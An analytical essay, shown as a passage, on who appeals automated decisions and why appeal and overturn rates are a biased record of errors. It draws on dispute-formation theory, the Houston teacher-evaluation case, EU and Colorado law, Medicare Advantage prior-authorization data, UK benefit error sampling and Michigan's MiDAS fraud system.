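# Who Appeals Automated Decisions, and What Appeals Miss as a Source of Correction

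## How a wrong automated decision becomes an appeal

An appeal is a formal request by an affected person to have a decision changed, made either to the institution that decided or to an independent body such as a tribunal or court. Tax authorities, welfare agencies, health insurers, immigration services and online platforms all receive appeals. As they hand more of their decisions to software, lawmakers have come to rely on appeals as a safeguard against its errors. But when someone never learns of an error, or cannot spare the time to contest it, the wrong decision stands and the institution receives no sign of it. If the people who appeal also have more money, education or help than those who do not, then who appeals depends on resources as well as errors, and an institution that treats appeals as its record of mistakes will misjudge where those mistakes occur.

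The Houston Independent School District in Texas evaluated teachers with the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical method for predicting pupils' academic growth, and ended some teachers' contracts based on the results. The private company that designed EVAAS kept the source code and methodology as trade secrets. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts how twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process, because they could not meaningfully challenge the loss of their jobs without that information.

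### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a work in the sociology of law, gives the best-known account of how a wrong becomes a formal complaint. It divides the process into three steps. Naming is recognizing that an experience was harmful. Blaming is attributing the harm to someone else's fault and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming is requesting a remedy from whoever the person holds responsible. In one example, about asbestosis, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Compensation became possible only when they began to see their breathing as a problem, and an individual worker still had to hold the employer or the manufacturer responsible and ask for redress. A claim becomes a dispute if the other side rejects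 it, even in part or merely by stalling.

An automated decision adds a notice to the start of this sequence and an institution's response to the end, which makes seven stages: receiving and understanding the notice, seeing that the decision is wrong, blaming the institution, filing in time, presenting the case, winning, and having the ruling change later decisions. Suppose a Houston teacher lost her contract over a score that was wrong because the district's data credited her with another teacher's pupils.

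The letter has to reach her at her current address, in a language she reads. She then has to work out from a page of official language that her contract is ending, that a score is the reason, and that a deadline is already running. Some institutions don't tell people enough to do this. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research body, on American states that used algorithms and gave people no notice of a decision, an inadequate explanation, or too little information about how to appeal.

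Even a clear letter may give her only a number. She then knows that the district has judged her a poor teacher, but not that the judgment rests on another class's results. Naming therefore takes two steps here, which the asbestos example does not show. She learns of the harm from the notice, but she can find the error only by comparing the district's data with her own records. The comparison takes time, a copy of the class list, some numeracy, and enough confidence to doubt a statistical score. In Houston, the company's secrecy prevented anyone from checking properly.

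She may also believe the score, perhaps because she remembers a hard year. Felstiner and colleagues argue, from psychological research on how people assign causes, that people who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do see it as one. It seems plausible that a score encourages more self-blame than a supervisor's opinion would, because it looks like a measurement, but Felstiner and colleagues were writing about disputes in general and did not test this.

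To file an appeal, people have to complete a form, meet a deadline and sometimes pay a fee. They also need some belief that they will get a reply. Lyons and colleagues report that in Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, 245 had chosen not to appeal, and some of them said they did not know how or expected no response. Experience with the legal system seems to help. Felstiner and colleagues cite a study of new members of a prepaid legal services plan, which found that those who had consulted a lawyer before were more likely to use the plan.

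Once the teacher has filed, she has to show a reviewer that the pupils on one list do not match the pupils on another. Her feeling that the district has treated her unfairly is not enough. A lawyer or a union representative can help her make the case, at a price, but may also persuade her to drop it. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay found that in consumer disputes over small sums, lawyers typically persuaded clients that the complaint was not serious, had no remedy or was not worth pursuing. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of one's legal rights as barriers for anyone who has to go to court.

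The remedy a teacher can get depends on who hears her appeal. In the Australian system that Lyons and colleagues take as their model, a merits review covers the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace the old decision with a new one. A court conducting judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful, and if it was not, the court can order the original decision maker to decide again. A teacher with a strong case on the facts could therefore win in court and still receive the same score again.

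Even if she gets her job back, her appeal won't correct next year's scores unless someone at the district traces the error to the matching of class lists, fixes it, and reopens the other cases it affected. She cannot complete this last stage herself, and the colleague who received credit for her pupils may have gained from the mix-up and has no reason to report it.

Felstiner and colleagues argue that only a small fraction of injurious experiences become disputes, and that most people drop out well before a hearing: they do not perceive the injury, do not find anyone at fault, or complain only to friends and family. Their framework rests on a few earlier studies, and they did no counts of their own. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, objected that perceiving an injury, blaming someone and making a claim are hard to separate, and that surveys cannot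 capture many of the injuries that nobody perceives. Felstiner and colleagues had already recognised that asking shipyard workers about their symptoms changes what the workers notice. They proposed using an outside measure instead. If 30 per cent of a population exposed to radiation will develop cancer and only 10 per cent know that they are ill, researchers can see the gap without asking anyone. For automated decisions, the equivalent measure is an independent estimate of how many are wrong. Without one, a low number of appeals could mean either that few decisions are wrong or that many people affected by wrong decisions do not appeal.

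Felstiner and colleagues also suspect that fee waivers, small claims courts and legal aid may widen inequality. These reforms help at the late stages, where inequality is easiest to see. If many people have already dropped out at the early stages because they lacked resources, the help goes to those who had the means to get that far. This suspicion needs testing for each kind of decision.

### Terms and scope

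Internal review is a second look at a decision by the institution that made it, and is usually the first form of appeal on offer. Three rates describe what happens to a body of decisions:

- The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong under the rules that apply to them, whether or not anyone appeals.
- The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal.
- The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes wholly or partly in the appellant's favour.

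An institution can compute its appeal and overturn rates from its own files. The overturn rate covers only the cases that reached a reviewer, so to learn its error rate, the institution has to have someone re-decide cases that nobody contested.

"Automated decision" here covers three arrangements. A model may make the decision itself, as when a classifier removes a post. A model may only select whom an official examines, as when a tax agency's software picks returns for audit. The official makes the finding, but the software determines who must respond to an audit. Or a program may apply fixed rules in bulk, as when it recalculates thousands of benefit payments using a set formula rather than a model trained on data.

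Much of the evidence on who appeals concerns decisions by officials, but it also bears on automated decisions because most of the seven stages happen on the recipient's side. A person who cannot follow the letter or afford the fee drops out whether an official or a program made the decision. Lyons and colleagues also observe that governments and algorithms both decide behind closed doors. Their paper *Conceptualising Contestability* analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that contributors thought algorithmic decisions needed the same processes of challenge as human ones. These opinions came mostly from universities and companies, and are weak evidence of how recipients behave.

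The comparison with officials' decisions is imperfect because an official can usually write down reasons, whereas the reasons for an opaque model's decision are hard to state, which probably makes its errors harder to see. Software also repeats a fault in every case that meets the same conditions, so an uncorrected fault can do far more harm than an official's mistake in a single case.

### Legal rights that depend on a request

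Recent laws on automated decisions give affected people rights but depend on them to use those rights. The oldest of the three considered here is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similar effect. Where the person has consented to such a decision, or a contract requires it, Article 22(3) obliges the organisation controlling the data to offer human intervention and to allow the person "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance suggests that this means an internal review but does not specify how to conduct it. The word "solely" also limits the article, since an organisation can argue that a decision in which an official took a real part is not covered.

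Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The remaining paragraphs, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, allow exceptions under EU or national law and limit the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 could help the Houston teacher see the error, but it does not give her a hearing.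 *The Right to Explanation (2025)*, a critical reading of the article, found structural weaknesses, particularly in its enforceability and accountability.

The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It left the wording of Article 86 unchanged, since the text from the Council of the European Union goes straight from changes to Article 77 to changes to Article 95. The Future of Privacy Forum timeline gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III where Annex III systems are concerned, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article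 86* shows. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that until December 2027 no Annex III system is legally high-risk and the right covers no decisions.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026, goes further towards an actual review. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It has a long list of exemptions, including technologies for fraud prevention. The deployer must give notice that it uses such technology. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, it must also describe the decision and the technology's part in it in plain language, and explain the affected person's rights. On request, the person can have inaccurate personal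 data corrected and can obtain "meaningful human review and reconsideration", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output.

The right of correction would let the teacher have the false class list corrected but not her score, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction. She would also need the human review to contest the score. If the district refused the review, she could not sue under the act, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post.

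### Justice for one person, information for the system

None of these three provisions requires an institution to learn from the objections it receives. Starting in 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the opportunities offered to correct violations. The act does not require anyone to count how many people asked for a review or how many reviews changed a decision.

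Appeals can do justice to the appellant, and they can supply a correction signal, meaning information about the errors of the institution or model. The laws deal mainly with the first purpose, which requires a right answer in the case at hand. For the correction signal to be useful, the appeals must also resemble the errors that nobody contested, or differ from them in ways the institution understands; the reviewer must record what went wrong; and someone must have the power to change the system. The Houston district, for example, could reinstate one teacher and close her file without fixing its faulty matching of class lists.

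Legal procedure tends to separate a remedy for one person from a change that would protect others. Felstiner and colleagues note that some victims of a defective product want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts award only money for unintentional harms, so a demand for safety becomes a payment to one person. Similarly, Lyons and colleagues argue that individual challenges to algorithms lead to reviews of individual decisions and may not reveal a bias that runs through the whole system. They think an audit is better suited to finding it.

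We can still learn a lot from a single case. The Houston lawsuit called into question a method the district used to evaluate teachers, not only its treatment of the twelve who sued. But one case can't show how common the error is or who else has suffered it. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman told how she had won damages from the police department after being strip-searched during a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. A count of claims against the police before the broadcast would presumably have missed most of them.

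## What appeal and overturn rates reveal about errors

The number of decisions that an institution reverses on appeal depends on how often it errs, but also on how many of the people it has wronged appeal, and how many of those win. The three multiply:

corrections per decision = error rate × share of the wronged who appeal × share of those appellants who win

The error rate in this formula covers only errors against the person concerned, because nobody appeals a favourable one.

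Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000 decisions about each of two groups. It gets 100 wrong in Group A. Of the people affected by those errors, 40 per cent appeal and 80 per cent of those win, so the agency makes 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 32 corrections. It gets 200 wrong in Group B, but only 10 per cent of the people affected appeal and 60 per cent of those win, so it makes 12 corrections. Group B has twice as many errors and fewer than half as many corrections. If the agency looks for faults where it has lost the most appeals, it will start with Group A and neglect Group B, even though 188 errors remain in Group B and 68 in Group A.

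Most of the gap in corrections arises because wronged people in Group B appeal less often than those in Group A. If they appealed as often, the agency would make 48 corrections in Group B, even at the lower success rate. Raising only their success rate to Group A's level would result in just 16.

The overturn rate does not reveal the problem either, partly because it also depends on how many people appeal correct refusals. Suppose the agency refuses 400 people in each group, and 20 of the correctly refused people in Group A and 4 in Group B appeal and lose.

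| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals by wronged people | 40 | 20 |
| Appeals by rightly refused people | 20 | 4 |
| Successful appeals | 32 | 12 |
| Appeal rate | 15% | 6% |
| Overturn rate | 53% | 50% |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 25% | 50% |

The agency's overturn rates are almost the same for the two groups, although its refusals in Group B are wrong twice as often. The agency can't use the number of refusals it corrected to calculate how many people it wrongly refused, because it would also need to know what share of those people appealed, and calculating that share requires the total it is trying to find.

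Low appeal rates would distort comparisons between groups less if they were equally low in each group. If 5 per cent of errors led to a correction in both groups, the agency would badly undercount its errors but would still see that Group B had twice as many. The ranking can become wrong when one group appeals more readily or argues its cases better. Comparisons over time have the same problem. If an agency shortens its appeal form, its corrections may double in a year even though it made no more errors than before.

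### Medicare Advantage denials in 2024

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some younger disabled people. Almost everyone in it needs prior authorization, the insurer's agreement to pay before treatment, for some treatments. Some insurers use artificial intelligence to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers must submit to the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

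Assume for now that every appeal was decided correctly, so each overturned denial was wrong and each upheld denial was right. Out of every 1,000 denials, 115 were appealed, and the insurers overturned 93 of those and upheld 22. If the 885 denials that were not appealed were all right, 93 in 1,000 were wrong, or about 9 per cent. If they were all wrong, the total rises to 978, or about 98 per cent.

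More generally, the lower bound is the appeal rate times the overturn rate. The upper bound is 100 per cent minus the share of denials that people appealed and insurers upheld. The gap between them is the share of denials that nobody appealed, here 88.5 per cent, so a higher overturn rate raises both bounds without narrowing the gap. The gap narrows only if someone reviews more of the uncontested denials, preferably a random sample.

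The overturn rate covers only appealed denials, which may not be typical. Applying it to all 4.1 million denials would make about 3.3 million of them wrong. The true number is lower if the people who appealed had the strongest cases. It could be higher if well-staffed medical practices appeal most of their denials while patients of overstretched practices give up on good cases. KFF could not break the figures down by type of service or plan because CMS did not collect them that way.

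Many good cases may go uncontested. The appeal rate rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024. If the people with the best cases had already been appealing in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the overturn rate, but it stayed above 80 per cent every year. This evidence is only suggestive, because enrolment grew by half over the same period and some insurers changed which services needed authorization.

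Even 9 per cent may be too high a lower bound. As KFF points out, an insurer may overturn a denial because the original request lacked a required document. Suppose a doctor's office requests a stay in a nursing facility but forgets to attach the hospital's notes. The insurer refuses, then approves the stay when the office appeals with the notes. The patient needed the care all along, but the refusal may have been correct on the file the insurer had. If half of the successful appeals were like this, the lower bound would fall below 5 per cent, and if all of them were, it would fall to zero. An insurer that wanted to learn from its reversals would also have to separate these cases, which suggest a problem with the request form or the doctor's office, from refusals made despite complete notes, which suggest a problem with the medical review.

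The assumption that appeals are decided correctly also fails when a reviewer upholds a wrong denial, as an insurer may do when reviewing its own decision. Any such case raises the upper bound.

Comparisons between insurers are no more reliable. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6 per cent, and the lowest overturn rate, 51.0 per cent. Its share of wrong denials could therefore lie anywhere between 0.8 and 99.2 per cent. Centene's overturn rate was 95.5 per cent. Kaiser's denials may be sounder, but Kaiser also generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, whose doctors may be less inclined to contest its denials.

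A service whose denials are appealed more often can have a lower overturn rate. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorization for only a few services, and KFF gives results for three of them in 2022. For non-emergency ambulance transport, people appealed 19.6 per cent of denials and won 26.3 per cent of the appeals. For certain medical equipment and supplies, a category that includes powered wheelchairs and artificial legs, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials and won 63.9 per cent of the appeals. The equipment decisions look far worse by the overturn rate, but multiplying the two rates shows that appeals reversed a larger share of all ambulance denials, about 5 per cent compared with 1 per cent for equipment. Neither comparison establishes which service had more wrong denials.

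### Why the 2025 figures do not show a trend

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 overturn rates of 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace. The Medicare Advantage rate comes from different data from the earlier figure of 80.7 per cent, so the gap between them may not reflect a real fall.

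The 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers. KFF's 2025 figure comes from data the largest insurers posted on their websites, covering 69 per cent of Medicare Advantage enrolment, and leaves out urgent requests. In its guidance, CMS asks insurers to combine all levels of appeal in the 2025 figure, including external reviews, while the 2024 figure covers only the insurers' own reconsiderations.

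The insurers also had to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals, so KFF could not add up their appeals and weighted each insurer by its enrolment instead. This by itself can change the result a great deal. For example, one insurer might overturn 90 per cent of 9,000 appeals, and another with the same enrolment might overturn 40 per cent of 1,000. Together they overturn 8,500 of 10,000 appeals, or 85 per cent, but the average weighted by enrolment is 65 per cent.

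No one can calculate bounds for 2025 as they can for 2024, because the insurers did not have to report how many denials people appealed. KFF notes that an insurer reporting an overturn rate of zero may have received no appeals, or may have received many and rejected them all. A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would require insurers to report these counts.

The differences between the three markets in 2025 are also hard to interpret. Their members differ in age, health and the treatments they need. Only Medicare Advantage plans must automatically forward the denials they uphold to an independent reviewer, which may make these plans more willing to overturn a denial at the first appeal.

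### The case for trusting appeals

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives a reason to think that most unappealed cases were decided correctly. People who lose a case have information about whether the decision was wrong, and a right of appeal uses this information at low cost because the higher tribunal sits only when someone objects. Shavell argues that this can be a better use of money than making every first decision more careful. The losing parties' information also explains why the law lets them start an appeal instead of having the higher tribunal pick cases.

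The cost of appealing can deter people who were rightly refused without deterring those who were wrongly refused. Suppose a benefit is worth $2,000, and a reviewer would reverse 80 per cent of wrong refusals but only 20 per cent of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $1,600 on average to someone wrongly refused and $400 to someone rightly refused. If appealing costs $1,000 in time and money, only the wrongly refused person gains by doing it. The same holds for any cost between $400 and $1,600. The agency can add a fee if the cost is below that range, or offer a subsidy if it is above.

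If sorting were perfect, everyone who was wrongly refused would appeal and nobody else would, so the appeal rate would equal the share of refusals that were wrong. For Medicare Advantage, this would mean that 11.5 per cent of denials were wrong, which is close to the lower bound. It would also mean that reviewers were wrong every time they rejected an appeal.

This depends on people knowing whether they were wronged, which the Houston teacher could not tell from her score alone. People also have to judge their chances correctly. If someone with a good case for the $2,000 benefit believes that reviewers reverse only 40 per cent of wrong refusals, they will value the appeal at $800 and won't file it if it costs $1,000.

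The argument also holds only if appealing costs everyone roughly the same. Suppose an appeal costs people in Group A $500, because they have flexible jobs and are used to official forms, while it costs people in Group B $1,800 in lost wages, travel and help with the language. Only wronged people in Group A would appeal, and nobody in Group B would, even when the error was clear. A subsidy of more than $200 would lead wronged people in Group B to appeal. But if the agency paid it to everyone, the cost in Group A would fall below the $400 that an appeal is worth to a rightly refused person, so rightly refused people there would appeal too. No single fee or subsidy can lead only wronged people to appeal in both groups, because the groups' costs differ by more than $1,200, which is how much more an appeal is worth to a wronged person than to a rightly refused one.

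The amount at stake matters for the same reason. If the benefit were worth $500, an appeal that cost $1,000 would be worth only $400 to a wronged person, so no one would appeal and every error would stand. When little money is at stake, a lack of appeals is therefore weak evidence that decisions are right.

Shavell also assumes that appeal judges decide only on what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone has appealed, an assumption he defended against a critic, Edward Schwartz, in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). If judges reasoned that only wronged people appeal and so reversed every appealed decision, people who had been rightly refused would start appealing too, and the choice to appeal would no longer separate them from the wronged. Prior authorization differs from this model because the reviewer may see documents that were missing from the original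 request.

### Evidence from disability claims

Evidence from US disability insurance offers some support for Shavell. The Social Security Administration runs the programme, which pays people whose health prevents them from working. *An Empirical Analysis of the Social Security Disability Application, Appeal, and Award* (Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and colleagues, working paper 1997, journal article 1999) used a survey of older Americans to study who applied, appealed and received benefits. It found that the option to appeal raised the probability of an award from 46 to 73 per cent.

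Whether people considered themselves disabled was one of the best predictors of whether they appealed. People who said a health problem prevented them from working at all were nearly 25 percentage points more likely to appeal. Many socioeconomic variables were no longer statistically significant after controlling for health and disability. Poorer people with the same health problems do not seem to have been much less likely to appeal, which counts against the claim that appeals depend more on people's resources than on errors in the decisions.

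The sorting was far from complete, however. About 65 per cent of rejected applicants appealed. Of those who appealed, 76.8 per cent said their health prevented them from working, as did 52.2 per cent of those who did not appeal. These shares imply that about 27 per cent of the rejected applicants who considered themselves unable to work did not appeal, compared with about 53 per cent of the others. Delay may have discouraged people from appealing, since those who won benefits on appeal waited more than three times as long for an award as those who succeeded at the first attempt.

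The study is a limited test of Shavell's argument. A person's own view of their health is not the legal standard, and nobody re-decided the cases to see which refusals were wrong. People appealing also have a motive to describe themselves as unable to work, and the study assumes that this did not distort their answers. Relatively few people in the survey had reached the appeal stage, which may be why the study found no significant effect of income or education.

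The setting also favoured sorting, because applicants know a lot about their own health and a disability benefit can replace much of a person's income for years. About two-thirds of rejected applicants appealed, while fewer than one in eight Medicare Advantage denials were appealed. There is little reason to expect the same sorting when someone contests a small fine or a score they cannot check.

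### Cases that end before a ruling

Some filed cases end without a ruling, and these differ from the cases that reach one. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1982) is the classic account of this difference, and it concerns lawsuits that the parties can settle.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model through the law of negligence. One can place every accident on a line according to how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard as a point on that line. Each side estimates where its case lies, with some error. A trial takes place only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by a large enough margin, which the model writes as

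P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

Here P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, C is the combined cost of a trial, S is the combined cost of settling, and J is the damages. If a trial costs $20,000 more than a settlement and the damages are $100,000, the estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

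A disagreement about the facts produces such a gap only in close cases. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, they put the plaintiff's chances at 50 and 16 per cent, and the case goes to trial. If both think the case is very weak, the same disagreement gives estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, and they settle. Clear cases on either side of the standard therefore settle, and the courts see mainly the doubtful ones.

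Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard, as long as both sides had the same amount at stake and could predict results accurately. According to Klerman and Lee, this prediction has had only modest empirical support. One reason is that Priest and Klein knew that about 1 per cent of cases went to trial and wrongly inferred that the other 99 per cent settled. Later research showed that only about two-thirds of cases settle, and that judges end many others by ruling on motions.

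The more basic claim, that cases reaching trial are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. In a study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, experts read the files of settled and tried claims and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Ten per cent of the claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the claims without one. Someone who knew only the trial verdicts would therefore have underestimated how many claims had merit.

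This bias does not always run in the same direction. Klerman studied thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions from a period when judges began sending settled cases to juries anyway. Juries found 82 per cent of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37 per cent in those that had. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found almost no difference between settlements and trial awards. In the US Tax Court, cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. An institution therefore can't correct its figures by assuming that contested cases are always stronger or always weaker than the rest.

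A benefits agency or an insurer that handles cases in bulk may never negotiate a settlement, but internal review can have a similar effect. When a Medicare Advantage insurer reverses four in five of the denials that people appeal, the independent reviewer sees only the remaining fifth. The reviewer's overturn rate covers only those cases, so it could be low even if the insurer's original denials were often wrong.

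Priest and Klein went further and held that win rates show nothing about the law or the quality of the cases. Klerman and Lee reject this, citing a study of employment discrimination suits by Peter Siegelman and John Donohue. Siegelman and Donohue expected people who lost their jobs in a recession to bring weaker cases, because difficulty finding other work would give them more reason to sue. The plaintiffs' win rate did fall in recessions. A change in win rates can therefore be informative, but they could interpret this one only because they had a separate reason to expect a change in who was suing. Someone who saw only the win rates might have concluded that courts had become less favorable to employees.

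## Errors that no one appeals

People appeal when they know a decision has gone against them. Some wrong decisions are never appealed because they benefit their subject, harm someone who is not a party to the case, or harm someone who never finds out. A simpler form or a lower fee would do little to correct these errors.

### Favourable errors

A favourable error is a wrong decision that benefits its subject, who therefore has no reason to appeal. The owner of an under-assessed home won't ask for a higher tax bill, and someone an agency overpays has little reason to report it. Somebody else has to check the decisions to find these errors.

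Every year, a specialist team at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions takes a sample of benefit claims, decides whether each award is correct, and works out how much was overpaid or underpaid. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that in the financial year ending in 2026 the department overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2 per cent of its spending on benefits, and underpaid £1.2 billion, or 0.4 per cent. In Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, it overpaid 21 claims in every 100 and underpaid 2.

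These totals exaggerate the imbalance in the department's own mistakes, because the overpayments include fraud and claimants' mistakes while the underpayments include only official error. If we count only official error, overpayments and underpayments each come to 0.4 per cent of spending, but only the people the department underpays have a reason to complain.

The balance of overpayments and underpayments also differs by benefit. Official error in Universal Credit led to £610 million in overpayments and £350 million in underpayments. In Disability Living Allowance, which helps with the extra costs of long-term disability, the figures were £30 million and £190 million. Comparing the two benefits by their appeals would therefore be badly misleading, because even if every underpaid person appealed, appeals would reveal about 36 per cent of official error by value in Universal Credit and 86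 per cent in Disability Living Allowance.

Some people who gain from an error do not know about it. The department estimates that it overpaid £1.03 billion of Personal Independence Payment, another disability benefit, to people whose needs had eased but who could not reasonably be expected to know that they should report the change. It leaves this sum out of its headline figure.

The estimates also have gaps. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), sampling covered 91 per cent of benefit spending. The department assumes an error rate for benefits it has never measured, typically using the rate for a similar benefit. The sample also appears to include only claims in payment, so it would miss anyone the department wrongly refused altogether.

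An agency that changes its rules only when it loses appeals tends to become lenient towards the people who appeal. Suppose it refuses 200 self-employed claimants with irregular earnings. Half sent accounts prepared by an accountant, half sent handwritten accounts, and 30 in each half qualify. In the accountant group, 20 of the 30 who qualify appeal and win, while 5 of the 70 who don't qualify appeal and lose. The agency sees that reviewers reversed 20 of 25 refusals, decides that its rule is too strict, and starts approving every claim with accounts prepared by an accountant.

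The next year, the agency gets another 100 such claims. It wrongly approves 70 people instead of wrongly refusing 30. Its errors have more than doubled, but the change looks like a complete success because the appeals stop. Only 2 of the 30 qualifying claimants with handwritten accounts had appealed. The agency saw no pattern in those two appeals and goes on refusing the other 28 and people like them.

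Real agencies also answer to budget holders and auditors, who may push them to refuse more claims. Such pressure can outweigh the drift towards leniency. But it comes from outside the appeals system, and it may fall hardest on people who don't appeal, since a stricter rule for them leads to few reversals.

### Harm to people outside the case

Suppose a neighbour calls a child protection agency, the agency's software rates the risk to the child as low, and the agency closes the case without a visit. If the rating is wrong, the child stays in danger. The parents have no reason to object, the child may be too young to understand, and the neighbour may never hear what the agency decided. If the agency had instead opened an investigation by mistake, the parents would have had good reason to complain. An agency that adjusted its software in response to complaints would therefore learn about needless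 investigations but not about the children it should have visited.

The same problem arises when a court relies on a risk score to release a man before trial and he then attacks a stranger. The man won't appeal his release, and nobody could have known at the time who the victim would be.

Even a victim who learns of the decision may lack standing, the legal right to bring a case. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan sets out the test for US federal courts in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. Plaintiffs must show that they have suffered an injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a ruling in their favour would redress it. The injury must affect them personally and be "actual or imminent", not conjectural.

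A child whom the agency failed to visit might struggle to meet this test before any harm occurs, because a lawyer would have to show that harm was imminent. The stranger has a definite injury but has to connect it to the court's decision. An injury doesn't count if it results from the independent action of someone who is not before the court, and the attacker's choice looks like such an action. A ruling could bring the stranger money, but it could not undo the attack.

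Agencies can set different rules from the courts for their own reviews, so lawmakers could open those reviews to people whom the courts would turn away. A guardian independent of the parents could request a review of a closed child protection case. So could the person who made the report, as some online platforms let people who report a post appeal a decision to leave it up. Lawmakers could also let an ombudsman open a case without a complaint.

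Each of these options has drawbacks. If a neighbour could appeal, the agency would have to tell the neighbour something about the family's private life, and a neighbour with a grudge could harass the parents with repeated appeals. A guardian can act only on the cases that reach her. Nobody can give standing to a victim who can't yet be identified, so the only way to protect that person is to check a share of the cases in which the software found no risk.

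Later harm is also an unreliable sign of error. If a tool correctly rates 1,000 people as having a 2 per cent chance of committing a violent offence, about 20 of them will still commit one. If victims could appeal, they would challenge these correct ratings as well as the mistaken ones.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

People can also have standing and a strong case without knowing there is anything to contest. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for discrepancies in the records of people who had received unemployment benefits, decided whether they had committed fraud, and collected the money. The district court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it applied fixed rules the agency had written.

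When an employer's wage reports did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply, and everyone else had 14. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. It also recorded intentional fraud if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even when they indicated that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not determine whether a mistake was deliberate.

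One of its rules spread a person's earnings evenly over a period. The agency's notice listed wages of $733.45 for one claimant, Khadija Cole, in every week from early April to late June 2014. Someone who had earned money in only some of those weeks would appear to have hidden income in the others.

After a default finding of fraud, MiDAS issued a list of overpayments and two notices that had the same title and form number but different contents. In the list, the agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. The agency did not mention in the notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause, and it had not warned people in the questionnaire that failing to respond would count as fraud. If the claimant did not appeal, the agency seized their tax refunds and then their wages.

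Many of these notices went to places where people were unlikely to see them. The agency posted a questionnaire to Patti Jo Cahoo's online account in May 2014, almost a year after her benefits had ended. A year later it charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Kristen Mendyk's notices went to an address she had left, and the agency took almost $6,000 from her. Michelle Davison gave the agency her new address by telephone, but it never sent the questionnaire again. She said she learned of the finding only when her federal tax refund disappeared.

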